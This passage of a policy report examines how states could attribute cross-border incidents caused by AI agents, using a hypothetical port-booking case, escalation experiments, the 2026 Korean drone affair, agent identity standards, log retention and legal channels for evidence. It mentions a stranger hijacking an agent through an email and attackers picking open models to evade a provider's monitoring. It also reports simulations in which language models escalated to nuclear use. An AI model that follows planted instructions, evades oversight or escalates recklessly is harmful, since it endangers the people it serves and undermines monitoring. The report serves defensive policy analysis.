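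### What officers in training would do

*Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026), the newest experiment, deals with attacks whose sponsor is unclear or denies involvement. It surveyed 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet read about an attack in Somalia whose casualties were four American soldiers and eight civilians, then chose a response. The attack was either armed or cyber, and the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor.

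About 41 per cent of participants escalated after a cyberattack and 5 per cent after an armed attack. Part of this gap comes from how Sukin and Hedgecock define escalation, as crossing a line such as the one between cyber and armed force. Someone responding to a cyberattack has more ways to cross such a line. Sukin and Hedgecock therefore compared the results with what random choices would produce, which left a smaller but real effect. After a cyberattack by the Iranian-backed group, 54 per cent escalated, compared with 43 per cent expected at random. After an armed attack by the same group, 9 per cent escalated, compared with 29 per cent expected at random.

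The cadets escalated more often in reply to deniable attacks, but their replies were milder in absolute terms. When Iran's army carried out the attack, 27 per cent wanted an armed strike on Iran. When an Iranian-backed group did it, only 7 per cent did, although most cadets given that scenario thought the group had strong ties to Iran. The firebreak between cyber and armed conflict was also incomplete, as about a third of cadets preferred armed force in reply to a cyberattack.

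The most useful result for the port case concerns the group with no named sponsor. Sukin and Hedgecock asked 245 officer cadets to guess whether a state was behind it, and 58 per cent thought so, although the story included little evidence except that the attackers had crossed a border. Forty-four cadets named Iran, 29 China and 20 Russia.

Only 8 per cent of them wanted to retaliate against the state they suspected, and 72 per cent preferred to target the group itself. D would not have that option if its attacker were an importer living in A, because it could hardly attack her without attacking A.

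Research suggests that governments are more cautious than the cadets, who are not ministers and hold more hawkish views than civilians. Sukin and Hedgecock cite a study that found Gulf governments looked for ways to save face and reduce tensions after cyberattacks, even when they were confident about who was responsible. They also cite a survey in which Americans were less willing to retaliate against unaffiliated individuals than against states or terrorist groups. Convincing D that the importer acted alone might therefore settle the legal question and reduce the pressure to retaliate.

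### Balloons and drones in Korea

Private people have already provoked states by physical means. For years, South Korean activists, many of them defectors from the North, have sent balloons carrying leaflets across the border. In October 2014 North Korean soldiers fired machine guns at some of the balloons. Bullets landed in the South, and South Korean soldiers fired back. In June 2020, after complaining about leaflets, North Korea blew up an office where the two governments had met for talks. In 2024 the North responded to more leaflets by sending balloons full of rubbish, and the South suspended a military agreement and restarted its propaganda loudspeakers.

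Correct attribution doesn't always prevent retaliation. North Korea knew that activists had sent the leaflets, but it blamed Seoul for not stopping them. South Korea's parliament banned the launches in 2020, but its Constitutional Court struck down the ban in 2023 because it restricted free speech too much. The tension eased in June 2025, when South Korea's new president, Lee Jae Myung, switched off the loudspeakers and the North stopped its own broadcasts.

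The drone affair of 2026 involved more doubt about who was responsible. These were the main events:

- 27 September 2025 to 4 January 2026: Three South Koreans flew drones towards the North from an island near Incheon on four dates. According to Chen and Sun (2026), in *韩国法院宣判民间无人机“侵入朝鲜”案*, the first and last crashed in the North, and the two in November flew over the city of Kaesong and returned.
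- 10 January: North Korea published its accusation. It blamed the South's military and threatened to make it pay, as Daily Sabah's *North Korea vows to retaliate South’s drone incursions across border* reports. The South's military denied involvement, and Lee ordered an investigation.
- 12 January: Police and soldiers formed a task force of about 30 people. The defence minister said he was considering a joint investigation with the North, according to The Korea Times (2026).
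- February: Seoul announced that civilians had sent the drones, and the unification minister expressed regret. Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, called this "relatively reasonable" and asked for steps to prevent a repeat, as Financial News reports.
- 6 April: Lee expressed regret himself. Kim Yo Jong called this "very fortunate and wise", according to Fatimah (2026), in *North Korea welcomes Seoul regret over drones as 'wise'*.
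- 16 September: A court in Seoul gave the three civilians suspended prison sentences of six to eight months for flying heavy drones without notifying the authorities. The Korea Times' *3 civilians get suspended prison terms for flying drones into N. Korea* (2026) reports that it acquitted them of aiding the enemy.

North Korea had good reason to suspect the South's government. In October 2024 it had accused Seoul of flying drones over Pyongyang to drop leaflets. The Star's *South Korea says civilians sent drones to North Korea four times* (2026) reports that the unification minister later expressed regret for 18 drones sent under the previous president, Yoon Suk Yeol. Prosecutors accuse Yoon of trying to raise tensions to justify martial law, which he denies. When Seoul suggested that civilians had flown the later drones, little more than a year had passed since a state operation that looked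 much the same.

The later flights were not wholly private either. Lee confirmed in April that an official of the National Intelligence Service and a serving soldier had been involved, although he said the government had not intended the flights. ThreatCluster's *South Korean Officials Referred to Prosecutors Over North Korea Drone Incursions*, a summary of press reports, says the intelligence employee paid one of the civilians about $2,200. In January Lee had promised an investigation rather than insisting that no official was involved, so he did not have to correct himself in April.

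Kim Yo Jong said it hardly mattered who had flown the drones. According to Dawn's *Seoul issues denial as North Korea claims new drone incursions* (2026), she cared about the violation of North Korean airspace itself. A government in D's position could say the same of its port. Seoul seems to have satisfied her by taking the complaint seriously, expressing regret and promising to prevent more flights. Lee did this without saying that his government had ordered the flights, and A would need to do much the same in an apology.

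The drones had only filmed, and nobody was hurt, which made it easier for North Korea to respond mildly. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea shows rare civility toward South after President Lee expresses regret* reports that some experts saw the North's response as selective and aimed at influencing the South's behaviour. Relations remained hostile. In August, Kim Yo Jong mocked South Korea as an American puppet, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026* (2026).

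### Which dangers do agents increase?

Retaliation seems more likely when an incident happens during an existing crisis, causes physical harm, affects military or nuclear systems, or is repeated, and when officials have little time to check what happened. These conditions tend to occur together, and no study has measured how much each one matters. AI agents raise the likelihood of some of them more than others.

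Agents don't start crises, but their mistakes are as likely during a crisis as at any other time. A cautious government, by contrast, can suspend risky operations while tensions are high. Suppose that A and D spend 5 per cent of the year in crisis, and that agents in A cause one noticeable incident in D each year, at a random time. The chance that the incident falls within a crisis is 5 per cent. With ten independent incidents a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how more agents can make a badly timed incident much more likely even if each agent is no more dangerous than before.

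Repetition is the condition that agents most clearly make worse. One agent can send thousands of requests in a night, and agents running on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If a popular agent learned that cancelling other people's bookings was the quickest way to get a slot, hundreds of importers in A might unknowingly set off such cancellations in the same week. D would see many attackers in one country using the same method against the same target, and few investigators would suspect unconnected customers before a coordinated campaign.

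The effect on physical harm is less certain. Most of the known accidents involved websites and data. Even CARR's deliberate tampering with American water systems did not lead the United States to use force. An agent would have to do much more damage, probably including deaths, before an armed response became likely. Agents could help unskilled attackers cause that much damage, but no accident on this scale is publicly known.

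Military targets lie somewhere in between. Agents already probe public military websites for information, so they will produce more of the odd traffic that officials could mistake for preparations for an attack. Systems that control nuclear weapons should be far harder to reach, but an agent could still alarm a government by entering an ordinary military logistics system, as the teenagers behind Solar Sunrise did in 1998.

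Agents also work faster than the people investigating them. D doesn't have to respond as quickly as it was attacked, and it can usually wait if the damage has stopped. Officials feel rushed when the attack is still going on or they expect a worse one, and a persistent agent can lead them to believe both.

Under that pressure, officials might ask a language model for advice. Most of the evidence on what could happen then comes from simulations in which models play the leaders rather than advise them. In a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, five models ran the governments of invented countries. All five escalated unpredictably, and in rare cases they chose nuclear weapons. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of the games.

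By comparison, 9 per cent of the human teams in Schneider and colleagues' second scenario used nuclear weapons. The games had different rules, so comparing them reveals little about whether models are more warlike than people. A model that plays a president also has a different role from one that advises a minister, who can ignore its advice. The more immediate danger for D is that a minister asks a model how to punish A before anyone has established that A was responsible, and gets a detailed, confident answer.

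## How could an agent's traffic show whose agent it is?

D's minister would have less need to guess if the agent's requests had carried a reliable label, called an agent identifier. Engineers are drafting a web standard that would provide one kind. An identifier could lead D within minutes to a company that knows the importer's name, but it could not show whether anyone in A's government had given her orders. A person who means to attack the port can also leave it off, so identifiers are more useful for explaining accidents than for catching attackers.

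### What an identifier contains

Browsers and other programs usually send websites a short text with their name, called a User-Agent, but anyone can put any name there. The "oai" tag on the requests to the US Department of Education may have been just as easy to fake. An internet address is harder to fake, but it may identify only a rented server.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that would link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) developed the idea in *IDs for AI Systems*, where each running copy of an agent has its own identifier. Two copies of the same model can behave differently, for instance if a stranger has hijacked one. The identifier can also point to further information, such as earlier incidents or the agent that created this one.

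In one example, a user's agent creates several sub-agents, through different AI companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone service records each sub-agent's identifier. When victims complain, the police trace these identifiers back to the original agent and use the companies' logs to find the user.

An attacker could alter an identifier on its way to the website, invent one in someone else's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Chan and his co-authors think existing cryptography can defend against all three. Cryptography can't ensure that the issuer is honest or that the information attached to the identifier is accurate.

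The label does not have to display anyone's name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a car's number plate, which a registry can link to a driver. A trusted intermediary could hold the importer's name and disclose it when someone had a good reason to ask, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

### Permission as well as a name

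South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, would also have an agent prove what its user allowed it to do. They build on the systems that let people log in to one website with an account from another. The agent would present three tokens, which are small digital documents that a website can verify:

- A user token from an identity provider, such as Google, contains information about the person.
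- An agent token describes the agent.
- A delegation token, which the user signs, ties the other two together. It can set out what the agent may do, and it should have an expiry date or a way to cancel it.

The importer might sign a token that lets her agent book one slot for one container before Friday. If the agent then tried to cancel a stranger's slot, the port's software could detect that the token did not allow this and reject the request, whether or not a hijacker had instructed the agent to make it. This works only if the port checks tokens, and a port that lets any customer cancel any other customer's booking may not check them.

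South and colleagues say that ordinary language is a poor way to set such limits. They suggest that a model turn the user's wishes into precise rules for the user to approve. They also warn that people who see too many requests for approval stop reading them.

Payment companies have a commercial reason to build something similar. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol that ties a user's signed authorisation to the contents of a particular transaction, and a Visa protocol that authenticates agents to merchants. Merchants may adopt such checks sooner than port authorities, because a false order costs them money directly.

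### One signed request

The most advanced work on identifying agents to websites in general is Web Bot Auth, a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The current draft is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), by engineers at Cloudflare and Google. Suppose for a moment that a company runs the importer's agent on its own machines, as Meta does with Muse, and signs the agent's requests. A request to the port would then work like this:

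1. The company creates a pair of mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent prepares a request to the port's booking system. Its software uses the private key to compute a signature, a string of characters that nobody without that key could produce. At a minimum the signature covers the name of the port's site, the web address that leads to the public key, the times when the signature was made and expires, and a fingerprint of the key.
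3. The port's system fetches the public key from that address, or uses a saved copy. It checks that the fingerprint matches, that the signature is valid and that it has not expired.
4. If all is well, the port records the company's web address beside the request. It can now slow down or block everything from that address.

The port knows that someone with the company's key signed the request. Meunier and Major stress that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. If the company uses one key for all its customers, the port cannot tell them apart by signature. The importer's name, country and instructions stay in the company's records unless the company discloses them or a court orders it to. This is partly deliberate, because a key tied to one person would make that person easy to track.

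A valid signature may also fail to show what the agent requested. If the signature covers only the port's name, anybody who sees it can copy it onto a different request to the port until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. Cloudflare recommends about one minute, according to *web-bot-auth*, a blog post on the protocol. The signer can also cover the page and the content of the request, but the draft doesn't require this. The port would need a signature that covers both to prove that the company's agent had cancelled several hundred bookings, and not merely visited the site.

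In the original port case, the requests leave from a rented server in B, so the model company in C could not sign them this way. The importer, or whoever wrote her agent's software, would have to set up the keys.

Signatures can also fail when traffic passes through a relay. A signature addressed to the Portuguese web archive would not verify at the US Department of Education, because it names the wrong site. A cooperative relay could keep the original signature in its records or, where the original still verifies, forward it and add its own.

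### How many agents identify themselves

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025:

| What the developers documented | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No default practice of disclosing that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| A stable name and internet addresses that sites can check | 7 |
| Traffic that looks like a person using the Chrome browser | 6 |
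| Signed requests | 1 |

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the one agent that signed its requests. By contrast, the maker of Browser Use advertised that its agent browses "like a human". Perplexity defended its agents' conduct by arguing that an AI assistant fetching a page for a user works just like a human assistant.

These figures are almost a year old and predate Muse and OpenClaw's sudden fame. More companies may sign requests now. Staufer and colleagues also relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents, so they would have missed any undocumented practice. Because they counted products, their figures are weak evidence of the share of traffic that carries an identifier.

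DataDome, a company that sells protection against bots, states in its *AI traffic report* that 80 per cent of agents do not identify themselves properly and that 80 per cent of websites do not verify agents' identities. It counted 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of one of Meta's bots, and 7.9 million that falsely used ChatGPT's. The company profits from concern about bots, but its counts of fakes are plausible because a User-Agent is easy to copy.

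### Standards and registers

The signed-request draft is not yet a standard, though the IETF's working group had adopted it by 1 September 2026. According to *web-bot-auth*, the group was due to submit finished specifications about four months before that date. A related draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let agents publish a card with their identity, purpose and keys.

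NIST, the US standards agency, is at an earlier stage. Its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which describes the project as still planned. NIST has continued the discussion on its blog, most recently in October with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

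NIST's work may not help much with the port. Its concept paper is about how organisations should control agents that can access enterprise systems, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Identifying a private person's agent on a foreign website is a different problem, although the same tokens might work for both.

Governments also need to identify their own agents. In August, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa called for digital IDs for agents and said the government had no unified system for identifying them across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). If A's government has no list of its own agents, it can't be sure that the agent at D's port isn't one of them, so its denial could be wrong.

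*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a more ambitious scheme, in which an independent registry would tie every agent to an identified person or company, and organisations would admit only registered agents. It argues that today's protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation but not who is legally responsible for it.

A register would give D a name, which a signed request alone does not. But D would have to trust whoever kept it. If A's government ran the register, an entry describing the importer as a private citizen would be worth little more to D than A's denial. The port would also have to turn away customers from countries without a register and find a way to recognise unregistered agents that pose as people.

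Chan and colleagues propose a milder alternative, a separate channel for agents. A site could make this channel faster or less restricted to give agents a reason to use it, and could close it in an emergency without shutting out human customers. With such a channel, the port could have stopped the cancellations as soon as it noticed them and kept taking bookings from people.

### Missing, stolen and borrowed identities

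An agent running on an open-weight model at home carries no identifier unless its owner adds one. Chan and colleagues suggest that willing owners could get one from an automatic service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. South and colleagues think their tokens could work for self-hosted agents too. Neither idea would identify the agent of an owner who refuses to take part. A website can limit what unidentified visitors do, but it must first tell agents from people, and the usual tests for this are unreliable.

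Stolen identities are a harder problem because they pass every check. The hacktivist's stolen API keys led to their rightful owners, and a signature made through a stolen account would do the same. If someone steals the signing key itself, the company can remove the matching public key from its site, but other sites may keep accepting the stolen key until their saved copies of the public key expire. With the settings in Meunier and Major's example, that would take up to a day. Their draft has no faster way to revoke a key.

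Delegation tokens are safer if they expire quickly and websites check whether the user has cancelled them. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidance on protecting such tokens from misuse. It covers how to issue, verify and revoke them (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). These practices shorten the time a thief can use a stolen token, but they don't identify the thief.

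An attacker could frame A without stealing anything, by registering a web address that sounds like A's transport ministry, publishing his own key there and signing every request with it. D's system would find the signatures valid and record an address that wrongly pointed to A's government. D can guard against this by comparing the address with ones it already knows to be the ministry's. It would have more trouble with someone using a real identity lent by a friend.

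Chan and colleagues warn of false accusations against innocent users who lack the expertise to challenge the system, and they advise investigators not to treat an identifier as conclusive. Governments should follow the same advice. Analysts who examined the malware from the 2018 Olympics were suspicious of a clue because it looked too good. Officials may be less suspicious of a signature that passes a mathematical test, even though the test only shows that whoever made the signature had the key.

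### Dissidents and journalists

Suppose a dissident in A uses an agent to collect reports from foreign news sites that her government has banned. She could go to prison if a label led back to her. Chan and colleagues accept that even the threat of losing anonymity can deter whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. In their earlier paper, they warned that a government could force a company to reveal who was behind an agent, and that websites could track an identifier across the web as they do cookies. The system South and colleagues propose has a similar weakness, since the identity provider could see which services a person's agent uses.

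An agent can limit what it reveals by using a different pseudonym on each site, so that sites can't combine their records. It can also present a credential that proves a single fact, such as that a real person is answerable for it, without giving that person's name. A journalist can also decline to sign the agent's requests, and Meunier and Major say their protocol is the wrong choice for an agent that does not want to identify itself.

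The more convincing reply is to ask for identification only where an agent could do real harm. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with identifiers in areas such as large financial transactions, and would still let agents without them use services. A port could let anyone read its timetable, which is all the dissident needs to do, and ask for an identifier before an agent cancels a booking.

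This does not remove the conflict entirely, because an intermediary that can give the importer's name to D can also give a dissident's name to A. Chan and colleagues don't settle who should be able to request a name, or on what conditions. In the first hours of a crisis, D might only need to know that the agent was running on a private account, not a government one. A credential could confirm that without revealing a name, although a private account doesn't prove that its owner acted alone.

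### If attackers refuse to identify themselves

Identifiers can still help when no attacker uses them, because they let D explain some incidents and set them aside. Suppose, with invented numbers, that D suffers 100 harmful incidents from abroad in a year, of which 60 are agents' mistakes and 40 are attacks. Without identifiers, an incident has a 40 per cent chance of being an attack. If the agents behind 54 of the 60 mistakes carry identifiers and no attackers do, D can quickly trace those 54 incidents to their sources. Attacks then make up 40 of the remaining 46 incidents, or 87 per cent.

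D's investigators would then have fewer than half as many cases, and most of those would deserve their attention. But the six errant agents without identifiers would look more suspicious than before. An importer who ran an unsigned agent at home would look much more like an attacker, even though she had done nothing different.

Adoption is probably far below that level. If only one errant agent in ten carried an identifier, 94 incidents would remain unexplained and 43 per cent of them would be attacks, hardly more than at the start. Meunier and Major are therefore right, for now, that a missing signature gives a site no information about the sender. A port can reasonably demand more checks before it lets an unsigned visitor cancel bookings, but D's ministers would be wrong to treat the missing signature as evidence of hostility.

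The measures differ in which of the three versions of the port case they address:

| Measure | The importer attacks on purpose | Her agent makes a mistake | A stranger takes over her agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier or signed request | She can leave it off | Leads D to someone who can find her | Leads to her, not to the stranger |
| Delegation token with narrow limits | Little use, since she sets the limits | The port can refuse anything outside them | The same limits apply to the stranger |
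| Registered agents only | Keeps her out unless she registers, borrows a registration or poses as a person | Gives D a responsible person | Names her, and the stranger stays hidden |
| Separate channel for agents | She can use the human entrance | The port can close the channel | The port can close the channel |

These measures cover mistakes best. The most useful one against hijackings is to narrowly limit what the agent may do. None of them does much against a determined attacker.

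If D came to treat signed traffic as innocent, an angry importer could sign her attack and call it a mistake. A government could do the same through a private citizen's account. The signature would look the same as one from an agent that had gone wrong, so D would need to find out what the person had told the agent to do.

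## What records would settle the question, and could another state get them in time?

The best evidence of what the importer told her agent is the conversation itself, and more than one company may hold a copy. Some companies keep such conversations for 30 days and others don't keep them at all, but a formal request for evidence from one government to another usually takes months. D's chances therefore depend on getting somebody to save the records within the first few days. Even a complete record of the agent's work could not show whether an official had phoned the importer and asked her to attack.

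### Who holds what

Suppose the importer's agent is a copy of OpenClaw on the rented server in B, using a model from the company in C. The useful records are then spread over four countries:

| Record | Who may hold it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Her instructions and the model's replies | The server in B, the provider in C | Whether she asked for an attack or an early slot |
| Tool calls, and the text the agent read | The server in B, the provider in C | What the agent did, and whether a stranger's message prompted it |
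| Account and payment details | The companies in B and C | Who rented the server and paid for the model |
| Connection logs | The hosting company in B, the port in D | When each request left and arrived |
| Phone, message and bank records | The importer, her phone company and her bank in A | Whether anybody asked or paid her to do it |

If a stranger had taken over the agent, the first two kinds of record might contain an email ordering the cancellations and, minutes later, the first cancellation. D's ministers care most about the last kind of record, which has nothing to do with AI.

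The fullest record is probably in B. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the program stores the conversation and the tool calls in a database on the machine that runs it. The database also keeps the summaries that an agent writes when it compresses its memory, so investigators could see whether a summary had left out an instruction, as in the case of the deleted emails. Transcripts of scheduled runs, which may be the relevant ones if the agent was working overnight, have a separate retention setting. But the importer controls the server, so she can delete the database, or stop paying the rent and let the hosting company wipe the disk.

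### How long providers keep conversations

The provider's copy is harder for her to destroy, but it may not last long. The two leading American companies currently have these terms, according to OpenAI's developer documentation, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *API and data retention* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*:

| Type of use | OpenAI | Anthropic |
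|---|---|---|
| Personal chat account | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| The customer's own program calls the model | Up to 30 days in logs that OpenAI checks for abuse | Not kept by default, but 30 days for the Fable and Mythos models |
| An agent that the company hosts | Until the customer deletes the session | Until the customer deletes the session |
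| Conversations flagged as misuse | Longer if needed to prevent harm | Up to two years |

The importer's agent falls in the second row. If it used one of Anthropic's ordinary models and nothing set off an alarm, Anthropic might have no copy of the conversation by the next morning. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a looser limit of 30 days for deleting the same kind of customer's data. An agent that merely cancelled bookings might not have set off an alarm, so the records of an accident may disappear sooner than those of an obvious attack.

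Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule for its most capable models in June 2026, including for organisations that had previously arranged for it to keep nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse, such as a spying campaign, only shows up when its systems can compare many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) instead describes a system that looks for patterns across a customer's requests while the content stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn only the type of problem and how severe it is. If D asked OpenAI about such a customer, the company could not supply the conversation, because the customer would have the only copy. A lone importer probably would not get these terms, because OpenAI has to approve each customer.

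Account details can outlast conversations. OpenAI's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, lets the company keep some personal data after a user has deleted it, to deal with fraud, maintain security or keep financial records. D may therefore be able to identify who paid for the agent even if her instructions to it can no longer be recovered.

It can take much longer than thirty days to notice a problem. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened. OpenAI still had its own records, but a private customer's conversation could have been deleted weeks earlier.

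### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires some AI systems to keep logs for longer. The European Commission publishes two of the three relevant articles on its *Article 12* and *Article 26* pages, and activeMind.legal reproduces the third.

- Article 12: A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically for as long as it is in use.
- Article 19: The company that provides the system must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
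- Article 26: Whoever deploys the system must do the same with the logs under its control.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a regulation the European Union adopted in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as some in policing or hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a listed system already on the market by 2 December 2027 is covered only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not the systems are modified.

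Even then, the Act would probably not cover the importer's agent, because a program that books collection slots is not on the high-risk list. The list includes safety components of some critical infrastructure, but according to Orrick, the July changes exclude systems used only for convenience or efficiency, unless a failure would endanger people. Someone like Andrew, who used his agent to book gym classes, is exempt from a deployer's duties under Article 2(10), which applies to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes (Osborne Clarke, 2026).

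The Act is also vague about what a log must contain. Article 12 requires systems to log events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it sets out a detailed minimum only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. It does not mention the user's instructions, so a company could perhaps comply with a log that recorded every cancellation but not what the importer had asked for.

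### A log that reveals changes

If D obtains a log, it will want to know that nobody has rewritten it. A common safeguard is to chain the entries with hashes, which are short values calculated from data. Each entry contains the previous entry's hash, so its own hash depends on every earlier entry.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose fingerprints run to 64 characters. A toy version is easier to follow. Add up the letters of an entry (a = 1, b = 2, up to z = 26), and then calculate:

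hash = last three digits of (7 × previous hash + letter total)

Suppose the importer told her agent to shut the port. Afterwards she changes the first entry to "get earliest slot", whose letters total 187, and recalculates every hash that follows.

| Entry | Letter total | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Instruction: "shut the port" | 170 | 170 | 187 |
| 2. Tool call: "list slots" | 145 | 335 | 454 |
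| 3. Tool call: "cancel slots" | 123 | 468 | 301 |
| 4. Reply: "job done" | 65 | 341 | 172 |

The first entry uses zero as the previous hash. For the second, 7 × 170 + 145 = 1,335, so the hash is 335.

If she had changed only the words of the first entry, anyone checking the log would have noticed, because the new words give 187 and the log still has 170. If she recalculates everything, the chain has no visible fault, but it ends in 172 instead of 341. The safeguard therefore works only if somebody else recorded the 341 before she made the change. An agent could send its latest hash every few minutes to its provider or to a public timestamping service. With a real hash function, the recipient would learn almost nothing about the conversation from the hash.

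The toy function is easy to cheat because "port the shut" has the same letter total as "shut the port". Nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same SHA-256 hash.

A chain can't prove that the log is complete. If the importer deletes the third entry later, the hashes no longer match. But if her software never recorded the cancellations, the log goes straight from "list slots" to "job done", ends in 410, and passes every check. The log would also pass if she had given the real order to a second agent that kept no log.

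D can catch some omissions by comparing records. The port has a record of several hundred cancellations arriving that night, so a log without them must be incomplete. But the port has no such record of the importer's instructions, let alone of any conversation she may have had with an official in A.

### D asks for the records

The traditional way to get evidence from another country is mutual legal assistance, in which one state's authorities collect evidence for another's. D's request to C would go roughly like this:

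1. D's prosecutors describe the suspected crime and the records they want, have the request translated if necessary, and pass it to their justice ministry.
2. C's justice ministry checks that the request meets the treaty and C's own law. It may send the request back for more detail, or refuse it.
3. A prosecutor in C obtains a court order and serves it on the provider.
4. The provider hands over what it has, and C's authorities review it and send it to D.

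In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama found that such requests to the United States took about ten months on average. A year later, the Council of Europe's cybercrime committee put the normal range at six to 24 months. Some countries may have become faster, but they would have to be about ten times faster to provide records before a 30-day deletion rule erased them.

A government in a crisis won't wait that long. In 2025 India struck Pakistan 15 days after the attack in Kashmir. Albania was unusually patient in taking seven weeks to cut diplomatic ties with Iran, but a typical request takes even longer.

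The most urgent step is to preserve the data. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty with about 80 parties, lets D ask C to have the provider do this quickly, before D has prepared the full request. C must then keep the data safe for at least 60 days. Each party also has a contact point available day and night. D should send one preservation request to B for the server and another to C for the provider's logs, preferably on the first day.

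Preservation keeps stored records from being deleted, but it doesn't let D see them, and it can't recover a conversation that nobody stored. Neither Russia nor China is a party to the treaty, and even a party can refuse assistance that it thinks would harm its essential interests or that concerns a political offence.

A second protocol to the convention, open for signature since 2022, would speed up the process. D's authorities could order a provider in C to identify a customer, and if the provider had not answered within 30 days, they could ask C's government for help. The order would cover the customer's name and similar details but not her instructions. In an emergency, the round-the-clock contacts could arrange for a provider to disclose stored content quickly. But the protocol defines an emergency as a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety, so a queue of lorries would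 not qualify. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect, and only Serbia and Japan had ratified it by the end of 2024.

If C is the United States, D may be able to use the CLOUD Act of 2018, which allows agreements that let a foreign government send its orders straight to American companies. Britain has had such an agreement since 2022 and Australia since 2024. These agreements cover serious crimes and don't let the foreign government target Americans. They could shorten the wait considerably, but few countries have one, and a country that the United States distrusted would not get one.

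EU members have agreed on tighter deadlines for requests among themselves. Under a regulation that was due to apply from August 2026, a provider must answer another member state's order within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. Providers can evidently respond fast enough for a crisis if the law requires it. But the importer's case involves a rival state, and rivals are the least likely to sign such an agreement.

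The UN Convention against Cybercrime could eventually connect more states. It is meant to help them share electronic evidence of serious crimes, according to the United Nations' legal office. The treaty opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It needs 40 parties to take effect, according to UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, and does so 90 days after the fortieth state ratifies it. Azerbaijan ratified it in April 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, and Việt Nam News reports that Vietnam became the third state to do so that same month.

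All of these procedures are for criminal investigations. D can use them while it reasonably suspects a crime, but if the importer only wanted an early slot, there may have been no crime. C may refuse to help on those grounds, even though the records that prove her innocence are the ones most likely to reassure D.

### Faster ways to find out

The provider can tell the victim directly. After Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, it spent about ten days investigating, during which it banned accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Ten days would be quick enough for many crises, but OpenAI was far slower to tell Australia. A provider also can't warn anyone about misuse it doesn't see, and Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) points out that skilled attackers may choose open models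 or other companies to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

National incident response teams (CERTs) are usually the quickest contact for technical help. D's team could call B's, which could ask the hosting company to disconnect the server and copy its disk. In 2007, teams from Finland, Germany, Israel and Slovenia helped Estonia deal with the attacks. Technicians can often cooperate without settling who is to blame. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025) reports that national teams in Southeast Asia have met twice a year since 2020 to share intelligence and discuss incidents. These meetings are too rare to help overnight, but people who have met may be quicker to answer each other's calls.

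D can also look up the right officials in a UN directory of contact points, which opened in May 2024. By mid-2025 about 120 states had joined and listed roughly 300 people, with most states naming both a diplomat and a technical expert. Under the agreed procedure, which Pleil sets out, D's contact calls or emails A's, describes the incident, asks for information and says how urgent it is. A's contact answers at once if possible, or promises to look into it and estimates how long that will take. The two then choose their own channel, because the directory does not carry sensitive messages.

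That could help A as well as D. A could reply, "Our police are questioning her and we will report by Thursday," which is more useful than a bare denial because D can see on Thursday whether A kept its word.

The directory's record so far consists mostly of tests. The UN emails everyone listed and asks them to confirm receipt within 24 hours, according to Dominioni (2026) in *Confidence-building measures*, or 48, according to Pleil. In the two tests of 2024, 60 to 70 per cent did. If the contacts in A, B and C each had an independent 65 per cent chance of answering, all three would answer 27 per cent of the time. Many states list more than one person, which makes a reply more likely, but confirming receipt of an email is much easier than finding out whose agent shut down a port.

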